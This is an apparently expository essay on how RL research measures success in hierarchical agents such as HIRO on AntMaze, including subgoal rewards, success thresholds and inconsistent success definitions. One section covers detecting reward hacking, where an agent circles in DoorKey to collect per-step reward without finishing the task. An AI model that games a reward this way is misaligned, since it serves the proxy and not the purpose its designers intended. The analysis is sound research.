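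The extra reward after arrival is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because subtracting 1 from each reward should cancel it. An ant that stays on the target then receives 0 on every remaining step, so each earlier state has the same value as if the episode had ended on arrival, and IQL should learn the same values from both datasets. The experiment with shortened episodes is less conclusive than it looks. If the new dataset also had 1,000 episodes, it contained only about 250,000 steps of walking. And if the learner treated each cut as a truncation, it would have estimated the rewards after arrival without any data on them.

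The recordings also differ in ways unrelated to reward. In D4RL, "play" means the ant walks between hand-picked places, and "diverse" means its start and target are random. Minari's descriptions of the medium and large mazes use the two words the other way round. Perrin-isir's comparison of the "play" datasets therefore compared D4RL recordings of hand-picked journeys with Minari recordings of random ones. The walking policy is different too, and in Minari's medium and large mazes the ant sometimes flips over and cannot get up, though more than 80 per cent of the recorded episodes succeed. Any of these differences might make the data harder to learn from, and perrin-isir's tests do not separate their effects. A fair comparison would start by counting arrivals the same way on both benchmarks, since a score of 60 measures different things in Minari and D4RL.

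## Rewards for reaching subgoals inside a hierarchical agent

The returns discussed so far come from the environment's reward. A hierarchical agent also gives its low-level controller an internal reward for reaching subgoals. One episode therefore produces a low-level return, a high-level return and a success or failure. HIRO, the two-level agent of Nachum and colleagues, is a good example because its two rewards are completely separate.

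### Three numbers from one episode

Every ten steps, HIRO's high-level controller sets a subgoal g, a requested change in 15 measurements of the ant: three for the position of its torso, four for its orientation and eight for its joint angles. Let s stand for these 15 measurements. The change that the ant achieves in one step is s_{t+1} − s_t, and the low-level reward is minus the distance between the requested and the achieved change:

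r_t = −‖g_t − (s_{t+1} − s_t)‖ = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

After each step, the agent subtracts its change in state from the subgoal, so g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}. This keeps the target position fixed in the maze until the agent chooses a new subgoal. The low-level return is the sum of the subgoal rewards over the episode.

Before discounting and rescaling, the high-level return is the sum of the maze's own distance rewards. Success depends on the ant's position at the last step. Only these two measures use the maze's target.

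### An ant that stands still

Suppose the high-level controller requests no change, so g_t = 0, and the ant stands still, so s_{t+1} = s_t. The low-level reward is

−‖s_t + 0 − s_t‖ = 0

which is the maximum, because a distance cannot be negative. If this continues for all 500 steps, the low-level return is perfect and the ant has never left the start.

Now suppose the subgoal lies 2 units ahead and the ant walks towards it at 0.16 units a step, the speed of the ant that reached the target at step 300. Assume that its other measurements match the request exactly. After ten steps it has covered 1.6 of the 2 units, and its reward for the block is

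−(1.84 + 1.68 + … + 0.40) = −11.2

The ant has done 80 per cent of what the subgoal required but scores less than an ant that did nothing. Even a subgoal 1.6 units ahead, which the ant reaches exactly on the tenth step, gives a total reward of −7.2, because the ant loses reward at each earlier step for the distance remaining.

The next table extends the calculation to whole episodes in the U-shaped maze. All the walking ants move at the same speed, and the returns are undiscounted.

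| Behaviour | Subgoals | Low-level return | High-level return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the start | no change | 0 | −8,000 | no |
| Walks to the wall and waits | reached on time, then no change | −16 | −6,050 | no |
| Walks to the wall and waits | always 10 units ahead, beyond the wall | −4,980 | −6,050 | no |
| Arrives at step 300 | reached on time, then no change | −216 | −4,470 | yes |
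| Arrives at step 300 | always 10 units ahead, then no change | −2,740 | −4,470 | yes |

Two of the failures have higher low-level returns than both successes. The low-level return also varies more than tenfold between two ants that take the same route to the target, because it depends on the subgoals the high-level controller sets. It can rise during training because the ant walks better or because the subgoals have become easier, so it does not measure whether the agent is solving the task.

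HIRO creates no incentive to exploit this, because its low-level controller does not choose the subgoals and its high-level controller gets no reward when the ant reaches them. The incentive exists in agents that reward the high-level controller for setting reachable subgoals, as CHER does with a small weight.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, penalise the high-level controller by a weight λ₁ times the ratio

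distance to the subgoal at the end of the block / distance at the start

A lower ratio is better. The ratio adjusts for how far the ant starts from its subgoal, so an ant that starts 10 units away and ends 3 units away scores 0.3, better than the 0.4 of an ant that starts 5 units away and ends 2 units away. But if the subgoal is the ant's current position, the starting distance is zero, and Luo and colleagues set the ratio to 0, the best possible score.

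In the AntMaze experiments, a large λ₁ made the high-level controller put too much weight on reachability and explore less, as we would expect if choosing nearby subgoals is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Removing the penalty also hurt performance. Reachability therefore seems useful as a modest part of the high-level objective, but harmful if it outweighs the task.

### What the low-level return can diagnose

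The low-level return doesn't measure success, but it is useful for finding out why an agent fails, provided researchers also look at the subgoals. The two ants at the wall both fail with the same high-level return, but their low-level returns of −16 and −4,980 point to different faults. In the first case, the high-level controller directs the ant to wait, and the ant does so. In the second, the controller keeps setting subgoals that the ant cannot reach.

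The low-level return can also track walking skill if the tester keeps the subgoals fixed, but it may still not show how many subgoals the agent reaches. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) describes training a simulated two-legged robot to reach random configurations of its body. The training reward alone did not adequately capture the share of goals that the robot could reach reliably. The researchers therefore trained an additional value function on a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and used it to estimate the probability of reaching a random goal.

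A count of the subgoals an agent reaches is easier to interpret than a sum of distances, and some methods use such counts during training. For instance, *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a success rate of 50 per cent as the threshold for subgoal training. According to the paper, a lower threshold can undermine higher-level subgoals that depend on the ones being trained, while a higher threshold can slow learning.

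Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, use failures to locate difficult parts of a maze. Their low-level controller follows a chain of waypoints and receives −1 on each step until it comes close enough to the next one, when it receives 0. For each region of the maze, they calculate the share ρ of visits that belong to failed episodes, and multiply the planner's cost of entering the region by

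max(1, 5ρ)

The cost stays the same until a fifth of the visits fail, and it doubles at two fifths. In a maze with a bottleneck, the ant had repeatedly failed on a short path close to a wall. Because of the higher costs, the planner chose safer detours but still sent the ant through the bottleneck when there was no other route.

Neither a distance nor a count measures whether a miss did any harm. *S3* (2026) plots where the ant ends up after each subgoal in Ant Push, the task with the movable block, and marks a zone from which a push would permanently block the way to the goal. Two ants that end one unit from their subgoals get the same distance reward at that moment, even if only one of them is in this zone.

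A more direct way to find the weaker controller is to replace each one in turn and measure task success. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* reports this test on an agent with success rates of 50, 20 and 13 per cent in three ant mazes. Replacing its low-level controller with that of a better agent raised these rates by 30, 90 and 74 per cent of their original values. Replacing its high-level controller instead raised the first rate by 19 per cent of its original value and lowered the other two by 23 and 14 per cent of theirs. The low-level controller was therefore the main limitation, although the test did not use the low-level return.

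### How the subgoal reward affects success

The low-level reward is a poor measure of success, but it strongly affects what the ant learns to do. HIRO's reward gives most weight to movement across the floor, because subgoals can specify changes of up to 10 units in each horizontal coordinate but only fractions of a unit in most joint angles.

An appendix to *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* describes an experiment that removed this bias. The researchers divided each measurement's error by the range of changes allowed in a subgoal, which is 10 for each horizontal coordinate and 0.3 or 0.5 for each joint. All 15 measurements then contributed equally to the reward.

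Suppose a subgoal requires the ant to move 1.6 units and hold its posture. One ant holds its posture perfectly but does not move, while another walks the whole distance but ends with one lower-leg joint 0.15 radians off. At the end of the block, HIRO's reward is −1.6 for the first ant and −0.15 for the second. Rescaling changes these rewards to −0.16 and −0.5, so the ant that did not move scores higher.

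The experiment tested HIRO on three goals in the ant maze, with three training runs. The appendix contradicts itself about the result. According to the text, the ant reached only the nearby goal at (16, 0) "without reward normalization", but according to the figure's caption, this happened with normalised rewards. The caption is almost certainly right, because it fits the argument that HIRO depends on its bias towards movement, and because Nachum and colleagues' ant had already reached the far end of the maze with the original reward.

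The printed formula also reverses two of the signs in HIRO's, presumably by mistake. As written, it would penalise an ant at (16, 0) for standing still when its subgoal was to stay there.

A second test used a version of HIRO that learns its own representation of subgoals. Restricting the input to the same 15 measurements did no harm, but the agent reached none of the test goals when those measurements were rescaled. With only three runs per condition, these experiments cannot give precise success rates, but they suggest that changing the units of the subgoal reward can determine whether the ant gets round the maze.

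Nachum and colleagues tested larger changes, using ideas from FeUdal Networks, an earlier hierarchical agent. The variant with a reward for direction averaged 16 per cent on Ant Maze, with a spread of 33 percentage points across its ten runs. That is close to the largest spread possible with that average, so one or two runs probably learned the maze well while the others hardly ever reached the goal.

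A second variant set subgoals and measured distances in a learned representation of the state, and it never succeeded. Nachum and colleagues think HIRO did better because distances between raw states give the low-level controller a useful signal from the start of training, whereas a learned representation only becomes meaningful as it is trained.

Success also depends on how the high-level controller reuses old experience. A third variant changed only this and kept HIRO's subgoal reward. It also scored zero on Ant Maze, although it reached 56 per cent on Ant Push. Comparing the agents' low-level returns would not help explain these results, because the returns are in different units. Depending on the agent, they measure direction, distance in the maze or distance in a learned space.

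Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compared HIRO with HIRO-B, a similar agent whose subgoal reward is binary: it depends only on whether the agent reached the subgoal. They ran each agent five times on several tasks, including:

- Maze, a grid world with a dense task reward of 0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.1 for each step away.
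- Key-Chest, a grid world with a sparse reward of 1 for picking up a key and 5 for opening a chest.
- Ant Maze Sparse, where the ant receives 1 only when it reaches the goal.

In Maze, HIRO learned very fast and did better than HIRO-B, but its performance fell sharply in Key-Chest and Ant Maze Sparse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the distance-based subgoal reward, which seems to help most when the task reward is also frequent. This is plausible, since a low-level controller that quickly learns to reach subgoals is of little use while the high-level controller has no reward signal for learning which subgoals are worth setting. However, the tasks differ in more than reward density, and the poor results under sparse rewards do not by themselves show that a binary subgoal reward would do better. The grid-world curves also show episodic reward instead of success rate.

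### Subgoals reached and tasks completed

Recent papers more often show subgoals and task results together. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (2025) plots the subgoals that several agents set in a W-shaped ant maze beside the positions they reached. HIRO's subgoals were unachievable and could not guide the ant to the target. HRAC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, restricts subgoals to places the ant can reach in a few steps, but its subgoals frequently got stuck in local minima. Subgoals therefore need to lead towards the target as well as be reachable. The plot covers only one starting position, so it does not show how common these two faults are.

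Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, used the same low-level planner throughout, which tried to minimise its distance from the subgoal. They changed only where the subgoals came from, so the differences in success came from the choice of subgoals. They tested three pretrained models on 50 AntMaze tasks. The success rate was 0 per cent with waypoints spaced evenly between the model's internal representations of the current state and the goal, 35 per cent when a search procedure chose the subgoals, and 71 per cent when a trained network chose them.

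Reaching subgoals predicts success better when each subgoal is a necessary part of the task. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), which studies language-model agents on website tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the share of subgoals completed. Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.50 before reinforcement learning and 0.52 after it. These values may understate the relationship, because each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the many resulting ties can keep τ well below 1 even for a perfect predictor.

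An agent can complete every part of a task and still fail it. In one task in *HeLM* (2026), a robot has to press a red, a green and a blue button in that order. The subtask score is the percentage of the three presses completed. A separate indicator records whether the order was correct, but it does not affect the score, so a robot that presses all three buttons in the wrong order could score 100 per cent. *HeLM* therefore also reports a strict task success rate.

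## Using the gap between reward and success to detect reward hacking

An agent that earns a high return but rarely reaches its goal may be reward hacking, which means gaining reward without serving the reward's purpose. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this mismatch to automatically flag possible reward hacking in a system where a language model writes the reward function. The system raises an alarm if the agent's mean reward per episode exceeds 0.5 while its success rate is below 20 per cent.

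### How the alarm works

1. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in most experiments, reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python. If the code fails a test on dummy inputs, the model tries again.
2. An agent trains on this reward in a short probe run of 500 episodes in grid worlds, or 200 in simulated robot tasks.
3. The system measures the agent's success rate and mean reward. If the success rate is at least 95 per cent, refinement stops.
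4. Otherwise, the system checks for faults. Besides the hacking alarm, it has a warning that the shaping is too weak, which applies if both figures are below 0.1. A third warning, for stalled learning, needs more than 1,000 probe episodes and so never appears in these runs.
5. The language model receives its old code, the two figures and any warnings, and writes a new function. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains from scratch on the final version.

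The alarm works for cases like one in DoorKey-8×8, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every forward step, so 26 forward steps were enough to push the return above 0.5. The agent learned to walk in circles, much as the bicycle agent had in 1998, and collected a high reward with a success rate of about 5 per cent.

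### Results with and without the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues tested the system on nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for most conditions. The table shows success rates on the two grid worlds where refinement helped most.

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own sparse reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One generated reward, never refined | 58.3% | 31.2% |
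| Refined using the two figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refined using the figures and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refined using the figures, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training does not explain the improvement. Training with the sparse reward for as many episodes as the refined agents used in total gave a success rate of only 4.7 per cent on DoorKey-8×8. The fixed list, which the language model receives whatever the agent does, accounts for much of the gain. The further gain from the warnings is too uncertain to distinguish from zero on either task.

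In a DoorKey run that the paper gives as a worked example, the first reward function gave a reward of 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key, a milder version of the fault that led to circling. The success rates in the three probe runs were 29, 67 and 78 per cent, so none of the warnings could have appeared under the published thresholds. The language model's instructions already told it not to add per-step bonuses, and it still removed the faulty bonus without a warning. The final agent reached a success rate of 99 per cent.

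The hacking alarm may do harm. In a test with three runs per condition, switching it off raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent and left DoorKey-8×8 about the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false alarms that led the language model to spoil good rewards. They kept the alarm partly because they saw a modest benefit on UnlockPickup, but their table shows a higher success rate on that task without it, 25 per cent compared with 21. Three runs are too few to show that the alarm is harmful, but the results don't support keeping it.

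In a stricter comparison, refined and unrefined agents had the same initial reward function and the same full instructions. Across three language models and two tasks, refinement raised the average success rate in five of the six model-task combinations, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### False alarms in locomotion

Two of the robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, reward a simulated robot mainly for moving forward. They have no success condition, so the software reports every episode as unsuccessful, and the system treats the missing success rate as a measured zero. Because the mean reward is about 2,000, the alarm goes off in every round, and the language model responds by removing useful terms from the reward.

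One remedy is to supply a success condition. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts an episode in either task as a success if the robot walks 20 metres, and notes that such a measure does not depend on reward shaping. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) scores Hopper by the distance it travels and its average effort.

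Wang and colleagues removed success from the diagnosis and instead compared the mean returns in the two halves of the probe run. They diagnosed a decline if the second mean was below 0.9 times the first, and stagnation if the two differed by less than 5 per cent. The table shows the final returns.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| One generated reward, never refined | 2,190 | 485 |
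| Refined with the false alarm | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refined with the return trend | 2,215 | 472 |

The false alarms stopped, but the returns hardly improved. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the return-trend figures come from only six runs. On Hopper, the new version scored lower than the faulty one. Longer training helped far more. With the default reward and 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, Hopper reached 882.

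The replacement also cannot detect reward hacking, because it uses return alone. An agent learning to walk in circles for reward would have a rising return, so it would not trigger a warning. The rule also works only when returns are positive. According to *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), HalfCheetah's default reward is forward velocity minus a control cost, so a poor agent can have a negative return. If its return improved from −100 to −95, the rule would report a decline, because −95 is below 0.9 × −100 = −90.

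### What high reward with low success establishes

A proxy reward is hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy's return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

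The alarm uses results from only one policy, which is not enough to show that the DoorKey reward was hackable. By definition, that requires a second policy with a lower return but a higher success rate than the circling agent. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the route takes 20 forward steps, an agent that solves the task earns 1.4. The circling agent earns more than that only after 70 forward steps, so comparing these two policies can show that the reward is hackable only if episodes are long enough for the circling agent to pass 70.

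An agent can also trigger the alarm while it is still learning. One generated DoorKey reward gave 0.5 for picking up the key and, presumably, the same for opening the door. An agent that has learned to do both but has not yet found the goal earns 1.0 with a success rate of zero. It has learned much of the task, and it would earn more by finishing. An earlier version of the reward gave bonuses of 0.2 and 0.25 for these steps, and their total of 0.45 would not trigger the alarm on its own.

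Multiplying every reward by 10 can push the mean reward above 0.5 without making the proxy hackable. But an agent whose rewards are all negative can never trigger the alarm. The ant that waited at the wall had a return of −6,050 and no successes. Both figures are below 0.1, so the system would instead warn that the shaping was too weak.

Comparing two saved versions of the same agent would be more informative. If return rises between them while success falls, and the differences are too large to be due to chance, the two versions satisfy the definition. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The comparison would still miss an agent that never succeeded.

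Even then, a hackable reward is not necessarily a bad one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should count a result as hacking only if its true reward falls below a set threshold. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restates the resulting definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

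With the sparse-reward agent as the reference, this standard and the alarm can give different results in both directions. The circling agent succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, more than the reference agent's 2.3 per cent, so it would not count as hacking under this standard. In LavaGap, another of the grid worlds, agents trained on a single generated reward averaged 38 per cent success, below the reference agent's 64 per cent but well above the alarm's limit of 20 per cent. This applies the definition only roughly, because training may not find the best policy for a reward and Wang and colleagues did not test the correlation.

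### Return thresholds as a success criterion

Detecting reward hacking from the gap between reward and success requires a measure of success that is separate from the reward. Some benchmarks remove that independence by defining success as a return above a threshold. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft-landing task, an episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. A safe landing adds 100 points, and each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3. If a spacecraft that would have landed safely with 220 points fires its main engine for 100 more frames, it can still land safely, but the episode scores 190 and does not count as a solution.

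Averaging over episodes can produce the opposite error. In MountainCar, the agent receives −1 per step until the car reaches a hilltop or 200 steps have passed. By convention, the task is solved if the average return over 100 episodes is at least −110. An agent that reaches the hilltop after 90 steps in 85 per cent of its episodes and never reaches it in the rest averages −106.5 and passes, while an agent that always reaches it after 115 steps averages −115 and fails.

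Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, give threshold returns that "qualitatively indicate task success" for a simulated humanoid robot. In the reaching task, the robot can earn up to 5 points per step for staying upright, 5 for having its left hand within a metre of the target and 10 for having it within 5 centimetres. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) lists the threshold for this task as 12,000. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot whose hand never gets within 5 centimetres can earn at most 10,000, and one that meets the threshold must keep its hand that close for at least 200 steps. The threshold therefore excludes robots that reach the target only briefly as well as those that never reach it. On the 2026 paper's normalised scale, where random behaviour scores 0 and the threshold scores 1, a robot that never reaches the target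 can still score 0.83.

A success threshold can depend on which agents are in the comparison. For two sequences of video-game tasks, *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the threshold at 90 per cent of the average final return of the eight methods tested. If seven methods average 20 points and the eighth averages 4, the threshold is 16.2. Replacing the weak method with one that averages 20 raises the threshold to 18, so an episode with 17 points changes from a success to a failure.

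### When imitating high-return episodes helps or harms

Thresholds also affect learning, because many methods train a policy to imitate its own successful episodes. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this technique. Let π₀ be the original policy, Q(s, a) its chance of success after action a in state s, and V(s) its chance of success from s before it chooses an action. Perfect imitation of the successful episodes gives

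π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Actions that lead to success more often than average therefore become more likely. Russo proves that the new policy's success rate is never lower than the old one's, though the gain may be tiny. If a policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and their success rates are 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, its success rate rises only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

The guarantee extends to returns if the success label is faithful to them. One first rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels an episode with return Y a success with probability Y. The chance of success then equals the expected return, so improving one improves the other. A fixed threshold is only a proxy for this label. Russo proves that, in any state,

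gain with the threshold / gain with the faithful label = √(Ĩ / I) · ρ

The gain is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured by the true objective. I, the variance of Q across actions divided by the square of its mean, measures how much the choice of action affects success. Ĩ is the same quantity when success means passing the threshold, and ρ is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the two labels. Training on a threshold can produce a larger gain than training on the faithful label if the threshold separates good actions from bad ones more sharply, but it makes the policy worse by the true objective if ρ is negative.

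Russo's example has 100 actions, which the original policy chooses equally often. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. Russo gives these 99 actions slightly different reward distributions. The results below assume they all have the distribution in the middle of Russo's range.

| What counts as success | Chance for the reliable action | Chance for each other action | Average reward after imitation |
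|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 0.5071 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.5122 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 0.5068 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.5010 |

The original policy averages 0.5040. A threshold of 0.8 gives about 2.6 times the gain of the faithful label, but a threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse because it mostly selects lucky results from the volatile actions.

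In the U-shaped ant maze, a low return threshold for success can be more harmful than a high one. An ant that reaches the goal at step 300 has a return of −4,470, one that waits at the wall has −6,050, and one that reaches the goal at step 450 has −6,710. With a threshold of −5,000, only the early arrival counts as a success. With a threshold of −6,500, the ant at the wall also counts but the late arrival does not, so imitation would favour waiting at the wall over arriving late. If the label is the maze's own goal condition, both arrivals count and waiting at the wall does not, and Russo's guarantee applies directly to the success rate.

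## How hierarchical reinforcement learning papers define and count success

Researchers choose a maze's goal condition as well as its reward, and papers on hierarchical agents use different goal conditions. One counts an episode as a success if the ant ends within 5 units of the target, while another requires the ant to come within 1.5 units. The papers also differ in when they check the distance, which targets they test, how many episodes they run and which saved version of the agent they report. The same agent can therefore have different success rates depending on these choices, and rates from two papers may not be comparable even if both call the task Ant Maze.

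### The required distance

The table compares the rules in five papers, including two not yet discussed. *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and Shin, 2021) trains the high-level controller to set subgoals in the direction of landmarks, which are visited states that are either far apart or rarely seen. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sends the ant towards rarely visited places that it seems able to reach.

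| Paper | Maze | Task reward | Required distance | As a share of corridor width | When checked | Does arrival end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | U-shaped, 24 × 24 | minus the distance | 5 | 63% | last step | no |
| Kreidieh and colleagues | U-shaped, 24 × 24 | minus the distance | 5 | 63% | last step | no |
| Luo and colleagues | U-shaped, 24 × 24 | minus the distance | 5 | 63% | last step | no |
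| Kim and colleagues | U-shaped, 12 × 12 | minus the distance, or −1 until close | 2.5 | 63% | not stated | no |
| Kim and colleagues | W-shaped, 20 × 20 | minus the distance, or −1 until close | 1 | about 25% | on arrival | yes |
| Li and colleagues | U-shaped, 12 × 12 | 1 when close, otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 38% | not stated | no |

The distances mean little without the size of the maze. The smaller U-shaped maze is the larger one at half scale, with corridors 4 units wide instead of 8 and the target at (0, 8) instead of (0, 16). Kim and colleagues' distance of 2.5 units is also half of HIRO's 5, so the two rules are the same relative to maze size. The W-shaped maze has three corridors and two walls across 20 units, so each corridor is about 4 units wide if the corridors and walls are equally wide.

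In the U-shaped mazes, the target is in the middle of the square cell at the end of the corridor. HIRO's success circle has a radius of 63 per cent of the corridor's width and covers 97 per cent of that cell, so in practice its ant succeeds if it is in the last cell. In the smaller maze, the success circle used by Li and colleagues has a radius of 1.5 units and covers only 44 per cent of the cell. A radius of 0.5 units, as in the current public AntMaze, would cover 5 per cent.

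The difference is smaller when measured along the route. In the smaller maze, the route along the middle of the corridor is 24 units long. An ant following it succeeds after 21.5 units under the rule of Kim and colleagues, 22.5 under that of Li and colleagues, and 23.5 with a half-unit circle. None of these rules would count an ant on the wrong side of the wall, where it is still 6 units from the target. The choice of distance therefore matters mainly for ants that find the way but stop just short of the target.

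Using the same success distance in mazes of different sizes changes the task. With HIRO's distance of 5 units in the smaller maze, the ant would succeed after covering 19 of the route's 24 units, or 79 per cent of the route instead of 90.

The size of the maze also affects the success rate directly, because a longer corridor takes longer to learn. When Luo and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method in the larger maze, their results differed from the published ones, and they attributed the difference mainly to scale. Kim and colleagues had also tried a 24 × 24 maze, where they trained for 5 million steps instead of 1 million. Success rates after a million steps are therefore not directly comparable between mazes of different sizes.

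### Checking the last step or any step

Suppose an ant in the smaller maze comes within 2 units of the target at step 300, then drifts back along the corridor and is 3 units away when the episode ends at step 500.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Within 2.5 units at the last step | failure |
| Within 2.5 units at any step | success |
| Within 2.5 units, and the episode ends on arrival | success |
| Within 1.5 units at any step | failure |
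| Within 5 units at the last step | success |

For a given distance from the goal, an agent's any-step success rate is never lower than its last-step rate, because an ant that is inside the target area at the last step has been inside it at some step. For example, if an ant always reaches the target area but then wanders in and out, spending 30 per cent of its remaining time inside, its any-step rate is 100 per cent and its last-step rate is about 30 per cent.

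Which rule is fairer depends on what the agent has learned to do. HIRO's reward is highest when the ant stays at the target, so a last-step check tests behavior the ant was trained for. In the W-shaped maze of Kim and colleagues, the episode ends on arrival, so the ant gets no training in what to do afterwards. If the episode continued and success were checked at the last step, this ant might walk straight through the target circle and fail. When the episode ends on arrival, as it also does in D4RL, the result doesn't depend on whether the ant can stay at the target.

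Two of the papers do not state when success is checked in the U-shaped maze, where episodes run for the full 500 steps. A reader who wants to reproduce their success rates has to find the rule in the code.

Luo and colleagues count a maze episode as a success if its last reward is at least −5. Since the reward is minus the distance to the goal, this is the same test as HIRO's, but it would stop working if the reward changed. With a reward of −1 at every step until the ant arrives, every last reward would be at least −5, and an ant that never moved would have a success rate of 100 per cent. If the distance reward were multiplied by 0.1, any ant within 50 units of the goal would pass, and that range includes the whole maze. For their two robot-arm tasks, where the reward is −1 or 0, Luo and colleagues instead define success as a distance of at most 0.25. A distance rule would be safer for the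 maze too, because it doesn't depend on the reward.

### Random targets in training, the hardest one in testing

Kim et al. and Luo et al. follow HIRO in drawing a new random target for each training episode in the U-shaped maze, and then test only the target at the far end of the corridor. Kreidieh et al. also train on random targets, but test targets at the first corner, the second corner and the far end.

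We can calculate the effect on the success rate for the larger maze if we assume a point-sized ant that goes as near as it can to each target, within the parts of the maze it has learned, and stays there. The random targets come from the whole square, including the walls, as in HIRO's training.

| Where the ant can go | Random targets | Three targets | Far end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corridor | 54% | 33% | 0% |
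| First and second corridors | 79% | 67% | 0% |
| Whole maze | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first figure is so high because the 5-unit circle is large. The first corridor occupies the bottom third of the square, but an ant at its upper edge can also succeed on targets up to 5 units away, inside or beyond the wall. Together, those targets and the ones in the corridor make up 13/24 of the square.

Testing only the far end of the maze is the strictest measure and best shows whether the agent has solved the maze, but it hides partial progress. An agent that has learned two corridors scores the same as one that has learned nothing. Testing three targets distinguishes these agents if the paper reports each target separately, as Kreidieh and colleagues do. An average of 67 per cent could come from an ant that always reaches two of the three targets or from one that reaches every target two times out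 of three.

Success rates have the same ambiguity in Luo and colleagues' largest maze, where each episode's target is either (32, 8) or (66, 0). If both targets are equally likely, a 50 per cent success rate could mean that the ant always reaches one and never the other, or that it reaches each half the time.

Li and colleagues keep the start and the target fixed in both training and testing. The ant has only one journey to learn, but its reward is 0 until it gets within 1.5 units of the far end, and it has no nearer targets to practise on. Li and colleagues consider this setting much harder for exploration than random targets with a distance reward. Non-hierarchical learning performed poorly in it, and so did a hierarchical method without an exploration bonus. A low success rate in their maze may mean that the agent never found the target, whereas in HIRO's it may mean that the agent learned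 to reach other targets but not the one it was tested on.

The starting position also affects how often an agent succeeds. In the W-shaped maze of Kim and colleagues, the target is fixed but the ant starts at a random place. Some episodes begin in the target's corridor, where the ant only has to walk straight, so an agent can have a success rate above zero before it has learned to turn corners.

### Meta-World's written rule

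Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, gives all its users an explicit rule for evaluating agents. The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, states that researchers should use success rate and "not the episodic reward achieved during training". Each environment returns a success flag at every step, and an episode counts as a success if the flag is 1 at any point. An arm that puts an object in place and then knocks it away therefore succeeds, but it would fail under the last-step rule that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for their arms in 2017.

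The rule also fixes the number of attempts. In the multi-task version, an agent learns up to 50 tasks together, each with 50 goal positions. It then attempts every goal once, for up to 500 steps, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. With 50 tasks, this takes 2,500 episodes. The goals are the same as in training, so the score does not measure how well the agent handles new positions. The meta-learning version tests the agent on goals it did not see in training. The agent gets some practice episodes on these goals, then makes three scored attempts at each. Five new tasks with 40 goals each give 600 scored episodes.

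For a benchmark with many tasks, success rates are better to average than returns. They all lie between 0 and 1, so each task gets the same weight. Returns have no common scale, so the task with the largest rewards dominates their average.

When returns are averaged across tasks, the task with the largest returns can dominate the average, as two results from Kreidieh and colleagues show. In Ant Gather, where the ant earns 1 for each apple, their method had a maximum return of 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the standard hierarchical agent, a gain of 35 per cent. In a traffic task that rewards high speeds, the returns were 4,546 and 3,852, a gain of 18 per cent. The averages across both tasks are 2,275 for the new method and 1,928 for the standard one, and Ant Gather contributes only 0.15 per cent of the difference. An agent that collected no apples but earned 4,551 in traffic would have a higher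 average than either. Kreidieh and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the tasks separately.

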